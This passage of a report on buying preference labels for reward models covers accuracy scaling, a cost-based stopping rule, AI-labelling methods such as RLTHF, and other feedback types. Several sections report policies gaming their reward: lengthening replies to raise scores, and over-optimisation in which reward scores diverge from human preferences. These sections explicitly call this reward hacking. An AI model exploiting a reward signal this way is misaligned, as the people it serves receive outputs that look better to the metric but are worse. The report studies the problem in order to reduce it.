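accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

They do not state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they equate (log 10)/400 with 1/174, which is true only for natural logarithms. If the logarithm here is also natural, doubling the data adds 1.04 percentage points, close to the 1.1 that Stiennon and colleagues found. With base 10, it would add only 0.45.

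The two projects' results differ more on model size. In the summarisation data, doubling the size of the reward model helped as much as tripling the number of comparisons. By Bai and colleagues' formula, doubling the size helps only as much as adding 38% more comparisons, or about 30,000 for a developer who already has 80,000. In either case, a developer should compare the price of the next batch with the price of training and running a larger reward model.

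Bai and colleagues call the formula a rough fit. They had about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness when they fitted it, so applying it to larger datasets is extrapolation. When they trained on the summarisation data instead, accuracy jumped between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the results.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, shows that accuracy had "not yet plateaued" as Meta's own annotators produced data week by week, reaching 1,418,091 comparisons. The widely repeated claim that accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million is slightly wrong, because the report's full total of 2,919,326 includes public datasets, which supplied more than half of the comparisons.

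A rising curve is a poor reason to keep buying comparisons, because a logarithmic curve never levels off. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raises the curve by the same amount but costs twice as much as the previous doubling.

### Where to stop on a logarithmic curve

Differentiating the 2022 formula shows that, with D comparisons already collected, the next one raises accuracy by about 0.015/D. Let c be the label cost and V the value of one whole unit of accuracy, which is 100 times the value of a percentage point. The next comparison is worth buying as long as 0.015V/D is greater than c, so the developer should stop at

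D = 0.015V/c

Each label on this curve adds less than the one before, so it is safe to decide when to stop by looking only one label ahead, as long as the curve is accurate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 80,000 comparisons, a label costs $5, and a percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 million.

| Gain in accuracy | Total comparisons needed | Comparisons added | Cost of this step |
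|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 156,000 | 76,000 | $380,000 |
| Second point | 303,000 | 148,000 | $740,000 |
| Third point | 591,000 | 288,000 | $1,440,000 |

The first two points are worth buying, but not the third. V is $100 million, so the formula puts the stopping point at 300,000 comparisons.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by c gives cD = 0.015V. The developer should therefore stop when total spending on labels reaches 1.5 times the value of a percentage point, whatever a label costs. In the example, that total is $1.5 million, including the cost of the first 80,000 labels. If labels cost a tenth as much, the developer should buy ten times as many and spend the same amount.

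Buying twice the best number of comparisons reduces the net benefit more than buying half of it. Going from 80,000 comparisons to the best number, 300,000, has a net benefit of about $880,000. Stopping at 150,000 reduces this to about $590,000, and continuing to 600,000 reduces it to about $420,000. A developer who is unsure of V should still use its average in the formula rather than buy less, because only the average affects the expected benefit of a purchase. If a percentage point is equally likely to be worth $500,000 or $2 million, the average is $1.25 million and the stopping point rises to 375,000 comparisons.

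Developers usually buy labels in batches under contract, so the last contract worth signing begins before the stopping point. At $5 each, a $500,000 contract buys 100,000 comparisons. This adds accuracy worth about $610,000 if the developer already has 200,000 comparisons, but only about $430,000 if it has 300,000. The contract breaks even at about 253,000 existing comparisons, and beyond that the developer would have to negotiate a smaller order.

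The formula also assumes that accuracy can keep rising, but disagreement among people limits it. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with human choices 66.5% of the time, and people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A reward model can somewhat exceed the rate of agreement between people because it learns the typical choice rather than one person's. But as its accuracy approaches the limit, the next label adds less than 0.015/D, so the developer should stop earlier than the formula suggests.

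### What a comparison costs

Few published prices exist. The most recent comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each comparison its annotators produced. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes, and annotators could check facts with search engines and language models. A commercial buyer might pay more, because some annotators were co-authors who received no extra pay.

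An older estimate is far higher. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review of the model's release, suggested that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates. That is about $18 for each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. Those comparisons also took more work, since the annotators wrote the prompts and many dialogues ran to several turns.

The table applies D = 0.015V/c across this range of prices.

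| Label cost | If a point is worth $100,000 | If a point is worth $1 million | If a point is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| $0.70 | 214,000 | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| $5 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| $18 | 8,300 | 83,000 | 830,000 |

The largest figures are far outside the data behind the formula, so they show only that price is not the reason to stop. Time may be the reason, because the Skywork team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that pace, going from 80,000 comparisons to 300,000 would take about one and a half to two years.

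The formula can also give the minimum value of accuracy that would have justified a past purchase. If Meta's labels cost $25 million and its accuracy curve had the same slope as Anthropic's, the last batch was worth buying only if a percentage point of accuracy was worth at least $17 million. That value is not absurd for a company of Meta's size, but the report contains no sign that anyone made the calculation.

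Lambert notes that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, so a developer deciding whether to renew should use the renewal price for c. The developer should also count only the labels that pass quality checks.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

The value of reward-model accuracy is much less certain than the price of a label. *Llama 2* states that, all else being equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated" into a better chat model. Later evidence partly supports this.

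The *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper trained two small language models by reinforcement learning against each of four reward models. The second column below shows each reward model's average score on seven benchmarks, and the last two columns show the trained language models' average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Reward benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
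| Older, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Newer, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Newer, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies in both columns, and the weakest one left the Llama policy worse than it was before training. Between the lowest and highest reward scores, each extra point was associated with a gain of about 0.6 points for the Llama policy and 0.4 for the Qwen policy. But the table does not isolate the effect of more comparisons, because the four reward models differ in size, starting model and data.

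*RewardBench 2* found almost no effect over a wide range of scores. Reward models with very low scores on its benchmark trained worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of similar quality. If a developer's reward model is in such a range, V is close to zero and further comparisons aren't worth collecting. The two papers used different training prompts and different tests, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

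In simulations by Shang and colleagues, reward models that were more accurate on the RewardBench 2 questions tended to train worse policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a much better guide to which reward model would train the best policy. A developer who wants to put a dollar value on accuracy should therefore measure it on the prompts that the policy will train on.

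Average accuracy hides differences in how much each pair matters. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they thought one reply was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. *Llama 2* argues that the clear-cut pairs matter most for the final chat model. A batch of comparisons that raises average accuracy by a point may therefore be worth very little if the gain comes from near-ties, and much more if it comes from clear-cut pairs.

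A reward model's size can affect the trained policy in ways that the reward model's accuracy doesn't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* used one recipe to train reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest produced the best results on a chat benchmark. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies. Accuracy on a mathematics contest was about three points higher with the largest than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than one point. The value of a better reward model therefore depends on what the developer wants the policy to do.

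Extra comparisons may also help by making it safe to optimise the policy harder. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each under more pressure to score well on an early reward model. Human judges liked the summaries more at first, then less, and under the strongest pressure the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. A developer who buys more data but keeps the cautious training settings may see little improvement and wrongly blame the labels. This fits the theory of Aouad and colleagues, in which both limits have to rise together.

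A developer can replace V with two numbers that are easier to think about, the value of a point of policy quality and the number of policy points gained per point of accuracy. Suppose a point on the chat benchmarks is worth $2 million and a label costs $5. If the Skywork slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 held, and reward-benchmark scores rose with data as Anthropic's accuracy did, the stopping point would be between about 230,000 and 330,000 comparisons. On the RewardBench 2 plateau, the stopping point would be the developer's current number of comparisons. The disagreement over this slope affects the stopping point more than any remaining doubt about the 0.015 does.

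Aouad and colleagues' curve doesn't need this step because it relates the number of comparisons directly to policy quality. The same rule applies, with the slope of policy quality in log M replacing 0.015. That slope falls by only about 17% between 30,000 and 3 million comparisons, so a developer can measure it once and use it for several purchases. Measuring it requires at least two trained policies and enough human judgements to tell them apart.

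### How projects decide in practice

The published projects collected labels in rounds and retrained between them. Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches to freelancers and two labelling companies, then retrained on everything collected so far. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with their first model and 52,000 with a better one. They then collected 22,000 more over about five weeks, updating the model roughly weekly. Meta also collected labels in weekly batches and trained five versions of its chat model as the data came in.

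Collecting comparisons in rounds complicates the formula, because old comparisons become less useful as the chat model changes. Meta collected new comparisons before each new version for this reason. If an update made 300,000 old comparisons only as useful as 150,000 new ones, a developer who had correctly stopped at 300,000 would have reason to buy another 150,000.

The test sets are also small for deciding when to stop. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. At 63% accuracy, one set has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the accuracy gain from doubling the data on either the 2020 or the 2022 curve. Pooling sets from many batches reduces the error, but the older sets compare responses from older models.

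A noisy or uneven curve makes it easy to stop too soon. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the benchmark average after each of eight rounds in which people and language models filtered the data together. The first round raised the average from 71.0 to 74.0, and the next three added one point in total. The fifth round added 1.8 points, the sixth and seventh 0.2 each, and the eighth 1.8. A team that stopped after two successive gains of less than half a point would have stopped at 75.0 and missed the next four points.

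The same paper comes closest to a stopping rule based on returns. It advises other teams to stop spending once another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points on the benchmark average. This rule leaves out the price of a pair. In the paper's worked example, large-scale automatic curation costs a cent per pair, so a team using the 0.3-point threshold would pay up to about $33,000 per point. If people labelled all million pairs at the example's 50 cents each, the same threshold would mean paying up to $1.7 million per point. A team that uses the threshold should recalculate it for its own label price.

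*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that sends people only the comparisons where their judgement should help most. It runs in rounds until the reward model reaches the desired level of alignment or the labelling budget runs out.

None of these projects reports using a formal stopping rule. Meta made the clearest decision to stop, after collecting 27,540 demonstrations, which are example answers that people write for the model to imitate. Its researchers had examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, which suggested moving annotators to comparisons instead. The decision was informal, but Meta considered what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, which a rule based only on the accuracy curve leaves out.

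Later research treats this choice as a budgeting problem. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier work found demonstrations to be the better purchase on a small budget, with comparisons becoming more attractive as the budget grows. The 2026 paper looks for the range of splits between the two that come close to the best result, and examines whether a range found on small models carries over to large ones. If it does, a developer could use small models to find a reasonable split cheaply before signing a contract. In the formula, c should include both the vendor's price and the value of the best alternative purchase.

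Contracts often fix how much feedback a team will collect before it can calculate when to stop. Lambert writes that teams hope to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week of a typical six-week delivery. A team new to the process may see no improvement by then and still have to keep collecting data from models it has little confidence in. The money is already committed at that stage, so the formula can help only when the team is choosing the size of the contract or considering another one. A smaller first contract with an option to extend would let the team measure its own slope before committing the rest of the money.

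## When further comparisons add little, and when AI labels can replace them

A data curve predicts what the next batch of comparisons will add only if that batch resembles the earlier ones. A batch's coverage can matter far more than its size. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Doubling the data helped most with SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where it raised held-out accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. On all four datasets, larger reward models gained less from each doubling.

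Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a set of prepared questions about chat, safety and reasoning. More training data often didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it. On one part of the benchmark, apparently safety, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. But models trained on HH-RLHF did best on reasoning at every dataset size, so neither dataset was better overall. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much better a model does when trained on all of it than on 10–25% of it. A developer can run the same check on labels already bought with one extra training run.

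Later work supports the emphasis on content. The smallest reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, while an earlier 27-billion-parameter model from the same company averaged 71.2. The newer model also had a better starting model, so data curation explains only part of the improvement. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in several datasets. Its scores often didn't match the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, yet UltraFeedback was the best dataset for chat in the 2024 comparison. A dataset with many doubtful labels can still be the most useful one for a task it covers well.

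### How disagreement limits accuracy

The most accurate reward model possible always picks the reply that most people prefer, and its accuracy is the average share of people in that majority. Developers often know only the rate at which two annotators agree, which leaves this maximum accuracy uncertain.

Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% for general instructions. Two quite different situations would produce it:

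- Opinion splits 84 to 16 on every pair. Two people then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, and the ceiling is 84%.
- Everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.54/2, again 73%, but the ceiling is also 73%.

A reward model at 72% could therefore have between one and twelve points left to gain. For the news-summary test by Stiennon and colleagues, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 67% and 79%, so their reward model could have been at the ceiling or well below it.

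Collecting several labels per pair narrows the range, but using the share of annotators in the majority to measure predictability overestimates it. If three people choose at random, the majority still contains 75% of them on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, avoids this bias by splitting each item's annotators into two groups and using one group's labels to predict the other's. This gives the correct 50% for random choices.

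Small groups then cause the opposite error. When 84% of people prefer one reply, most of three annotators still favour the other about 7% of the time, and without a further correction the estimated ceiling falls to 79%. The emotion study therefore treats a classifier doing significantly better than the ceiling as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the two measurements followed different procedures, rather than as evidence that the classifier is superhuman.

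Reaching the accuracy ceiling is a reason to stop paying for labels to raise accuracy, but more labels may still improve the scores. Ten more labels on a pair that divides annotators 60 to 40 will not change the predicted winner, but they help show that the gap is small. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted win rates moved towards 50%.

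They describe all four datasets as very robust to noise, but percentages of peak accuracy overstate this robustness because guessing already scores 50%. A model that keeps 95% of a 70% peak has lost 3.5 points of its 20-point lead over guessing. A model that keeps 79% of a 65% peak scores about 51%, which is only one point better than guessing.

### New comparisons that repeat old ones

Comparisons also add little if they repeat the same prompts, the same kinds of reply or the same annotators' habits. For a simple average of m judgements whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judgements is

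m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judgements' errors is ρ = 0.1, the average of a hundred judgements is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones, and adding more can never make it more accurate than the average of ten. A reward model is more complicated than an average, but there too, more labels from one source cannot remove an error that they all share.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports signs of such repetition across the field. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 came directly or indirectly from the same base model or had trained on very similar data. As scores on that benchmark rose from about 80 to above 90, results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. A team that merged several of the datasets these models trained on could pay to process far more comparisons and gain little new information.

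The paper's remedy is to look for pairs similar to those the reward model gets wrong. When the model picks the wrong winner in a pair that people have checked, the system retrieves eight similar pairs from its unchecked pool. When the model gives the correct winner a probability p and picks it, the system retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a correct answer at 60% confidence brings in four new pairs and a correct answer at 90% brings in one. This is a form of active query selection, but it saves human labels because language models label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

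A simpler method, choosing pairs whose two replies differ more from each other, helped less. Shen and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one with dissimilar replies in each pair and the other chosen at random. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Shen and colleagues measured dissimilarity only within each pair, so their method cannot detect a new pair that duplicates an old one.

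### When the policy has moved on

Old comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, and buying more of the same kind may not help. Suppose people prefer longer replies up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but all the labelled replies have between 100 and 250 words. A reward model that can learn only a straight line will give longer replies higher scores at every length. Another million comparisons in the same range won't correct this error, even when the policy starts producing 600-word replies.

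*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, its best fit depends on which outputs it was trained on. Even unlimited comparisons of old outputs may therefore fail to produce the best policy. So a flat learning curve is a reason to end the current round of labelling, but not to stop collecting comparisons altogether.

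Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, they collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model, and retrained a small language model against it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. True reward rose over the rounds, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked much better than training on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample from every round.

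Old comparisons are therefore worth keeping, although the result doesn't show how much each one helps. By the fourth round, the combined dataset was about four times as large as the alternatives, which may explain much of its advantage. The decline after three rounds could help a developer decide when to stop collecting comparisons for good, but a project with larger models and more labels per round might see the decline earlier or later.

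The number of labels also affects over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Wolf and colleagues used a simulated set-up like the one in a 2023 study of the problem by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A simpler calculation shows why labels help. Let the true quality of replies have a standard deviation of 1, and let the reward model add an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. The policy returns the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies. If random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, quadrupling the labels halves e:

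| Labels | Error e | Score of the chosen reply | True quality | Share of the score due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 4 times as many | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 16 times as many | 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 6% |

The first quadrupling adds 0.6 to true quality and the second adds 0.2. The reward model's scores fall as it improves, so a developer who judged progress by them would conclude that the labels had done harm. This calculation covers only errors that average out, which excludes the straight-line model's mistake about length. Wolf and colleagues found that a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds, whichever method they used.

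A reward model can be updated without new comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a method that takes a reward model trained on old comparisons and keeps adapting it to the policy's current replies. In its test, the policy learned faster and reached a higher true reward than with an unadapted reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) instead trained a reward model for code on solutions collected from a policy throughout reinforcement learning, so the data covered a wide range of quality.

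### How hard it is to see a plateau

A developer who sees no gain from the last batch may simply have too small a test set. Suppose a reward model's accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of held-out comparisons required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

If the old and new models have separate test sets, the variance is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.416, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 33,000 comparisons per model. Testing both models on the same comparisons removes most of the noise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the pairs, the variance is about 0.10 and a single set of about 7,800 comparisons is enough.

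Doubling the training data has typically added about one point, so that is a realistic gain to look for. If both models are tested on the same 1,000 comparisons, a real one-point gain would reach significance only about 17% of the time, or about 8% if each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000. Detecting a half-point gain takes about four times as many test comparisons as detecting a one-point gain.

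The developer can avoid buying most of these labels by running both models first. Kuboyama (2026) points out in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that an item on which two models make the same prediction cannot affect which is more accurate. In the example, the models would pick different winners on only about 780 of the 7,800 pairs, so only those need labels. At $5 a label, separate test sets would cost about $326,000, a shared test set $39,000, and labeling only the disagreements $3,900.

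Kuboyama also gives an exact rule for stopping the test early. In this simple case, the developer can stop when one model's lead exceeds the number of unlabeled disagreements. With an expected split of about 429 to 351, the developer would typically stop after about 710 labels, so the rule saves few additional labels.

Labelling only the items on which two models disagree is enough to tell which is more accurate, but not to compare them on measures that depend on how confident each model is. Kuboyama made 108 comparisons of classifiers on nine datasets. Labels on the disagreements were enough to choose between the classifiers on accuracy in every comparison, but never on a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. Choosing on that measure required labels on more than half of the items on average, even when the items to label were picked in hindsight. A reward model's scores matter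 as well as which response it prefers, so a developer should still label some of the pairs on which the models agree.

A cost–benefit decision doesn't require statistical significance, however. Suppose the developer expects a gain of 1.0 point based on earlier curves, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a test with a standard error of one point then shows no gain. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an expected gain of 0.92 points, so the test result should hardly change the plan. Variation between training runs makes the result even less informative, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation.

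### RLTHF: sending people the doubtful labels

If most new comparisons are easy, an AI model may be able to label them and leave the rest to people. *RLTHF* starts with AI labels for every pair and uses a reward model to find the ones likely to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, picks the better reply in each pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then calculates how far it scores each labelled winner above the loser.
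3. The method sorts the pairs by this gap and finds two sharp bends in the resulting curve. Above the upper bend, called the elbow, the reward model strongly agrees with the AI label. Below the lower bend, called the knee, it agrees weakly or disagrees.
4. If the reward model contradicts a label strongly enough, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at a gap of +2, every label with a gap below −2 changes.
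5. People label pairs from that cut-off upwards, where the errors are likely to be most common.
6. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs that are safely above the knee. The developer retrains the reward model and returns to step 2.

To save more labels, the developer runs this loop on a random quarter of the data. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset.

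The experiments used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, with 93,000. Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, about 9,700 pairs, raised test accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Human labels for 7% of the summary comparisons, about 6,500 pairs, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on the summary comparisons.

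Most of the benefit disappeared without the repetition in step 6 and the safety margin above the knee. In a test that started from a weaker AI labeller, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7% with the same number of human labels. The training method was at fault rather than the labels, as in the collapses that Asghari and colleagues saw.

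With the full method, the five rounds added 4.9, 2.8, 2.0, 2.9 and 0.1 points. Fewer, larger rounds may work just as well, since the paper found no clear benefit from very small batches and suggests splitting the budget into about two rounds. Fewer rounds would suit a developer who buys labels under contract.

### What counted as a human label

The reported accuracies measure agreement with revised labels, not with the original annotators' labels. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data. They then used the revised labels both as the correct answers and as the "human" labels that RLTHF could request.

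Revising the labels has some justification, because language models trained on the revised labels did better than those trained on the originals. But it makes the task easier, because the revised labels are ones that a reward model has already proved able to learn, and the simulated annotators never make mistakes. This explains how accuracy could approach 90% on data where real people disagree much more often.

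The paper also trained a language model directly on each set of labels. The table shows how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
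| All human, revised | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the full set of revised labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points in win rate. With 4,000 test prompts, these margins are about twice the standard error if the win rates are independent, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

The comparison between AI labels and the original human labels is more relevant to a developer with ordinary annotators. The original labels did better by only 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on the summaries. GPT-4o also matched the revised labels about as often as the original annotators did (75% for both on HH-RLHF, and 79% compared with 80% on the summaries). On these two datasets, replacing all the human labels with AI ones would have lowered performance only slightly. The larger gains came from simulated annotators who were more reliable than the real ones. Human labels are therefore most worth buying when the annotators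 know something the AI model does not, such as a company's own requirements.

AI labels are also far cheaper. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* puts human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example and cheap synthetic annotation at $0.001. At those prices, 161,000 AI labels would cost $161, RLTHF's 9,700 human labels would cost about $5,000 to $10,000, and having people label all 161,000 examples would cost about $80,000 to $161,000.

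### Errors that AI models and people share

RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with the general pattern, so it misses errors that the AI labeller makes consistently. Suppose the labeller favours confident answers even when they are wrong. The reward model learns this bias, gives those answers high scores, and places the pairs above the elbow, where the method accepts the AI label. If the labeller happens to label one such pair correctly, the reward model may contradict it strongly enough for step 4 to replace the correct label with a wrong one.

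The method's one safeguard is to have people check a small sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. For HH-RLHF, that is at most about 160 pairs. If all the errors concern one topic that makes up 0.5% of the trusted pairs, a sample of 160 has a 45% chance of missing the topic. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, the sample should contain about eight errors, but 95% agreement would probably seem good enough to continue.

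A larger sample would catch more of the errors that only the AI model makes. It would not help if the people checking the labels also favor confident answers, because they would approve the wrong labels. People and the AI model would then agree often, the reward model would be accurate on held-out comparisons, and every stopping rule based on either measure would indicate that collection should stop.

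Using several AI judges has the same limitation. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested AI judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them. When the judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the final human ruling, and the paper concludes that people are essential for those cases. It also suggests choosing judges that agree with one another, or combining their verdicts, to make the training signal less noisy. This makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because judges can share the same mistakes. The tests used a single document designed to be difficult, so results may differ on other documents.

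Finding shared errors requires a check whose mistakes have a different cause. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to look up factual claims and have code run to check that it worked, but they also consulted language models, which may make some of their errors more like the AI labeller's. *CodeScaler* bases its labels on tests rather than human or AI opinions, counting a solution as good if it passes every test for the problem and bad if it fails any. A persuasive explanation cannot influence a test, but weak tests will pass faulty code, so the developers chose 24,000 problems with verified tests.

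A developer who audits a random sample of the trusted pairs, as with the pairs that an uncertainty-based algorithm skips, should therefore have an expert check each one slowly and expect to pay much more per pair.

### Spending the next dollar on other feedback

When another comparison is no longer worth paying for, a different kind of feedback may still be worth its price. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a choice between two kinds. Two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how risky a post is. A person can either say which guess is closer, at a cost of 1, or investigate and supply the true value, at a cost of ρ. The true value also shows which guess was closer.

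For a budget that does not depend on the individual item, they prove that the best plan includes some preferences if

ρ > (information gained from a true label) / (information gained from a preference)

Here, an answer's information is how much it explains of the variation relevant to the final estimate, beyond what the AI guesses already explain. If a true label provides 10 units of information and a preference provides 2, the developer should buy some preferences when a true label costs more than five times as much as a preference.

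Preferences cannot completely replace true labels, however cheap they are. Dong and colleagues prove that if true labels contain any information that preferences lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero. For example, if two AI models both overestimate every risk, a person can say which is closer without revealing that both are too high. A developer who relies on AI labels faces the same problem when the models share an error.

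They tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, using guesses from two language models. It gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and the intervals still contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended. However, they calculated the preferences from the human ratings, so they did not measure what real preferences would cost or how often people would get them wrong. The method also estimates a single statistic, so the proof does not cover reward models, although the condition on ρ is a useful guide for them.

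A developer can also ask a more informative question about the same pair. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents a method that chooses between plain comparisons and questions about how much one feature would have to change to make two options equally good. The method asks the harder question when it would yield more information per unit of time and effort. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which such questions took only about 15% more time and effort, so they would need to be only about 15% more informative to be worth asking instead.

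With simulated decision-makers, the method used the harder questions for about 20% of its queries on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one. People may find it much harder to say how much shorter a chatbot's reply would have to be to match another.

Demonstrations are another option. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* measured how splitting the annotation budget between demonstrations and feedback for reinforcement learning affects results. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result. The paper proposes trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding those within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the larger model. The chosen split was also within tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases when the tolerance was 5%, and in 97.1% when it was 10%.

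These tolerances are generous. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, a 10% tolerance accepts 72%, a large difference to a developer who would pay $1 million for one percentage point. The trial's five splits also range from all demonstrations to none, each at the full budget, so a developer starting with no labels would have to buy the full budget of both kinds, twice the planned amount. The procedure makes more sense when public data or cheap AI labels replace the human labels.

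Most of the experiments used a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the budgets stopped at 15,000 examples. The paper also varied the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a comparison. The range of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. Buying no demonstrations consistently did worse than the other splits, so a developer who has bought only comparisons should probably try some demonstrations before buying more comparisons.
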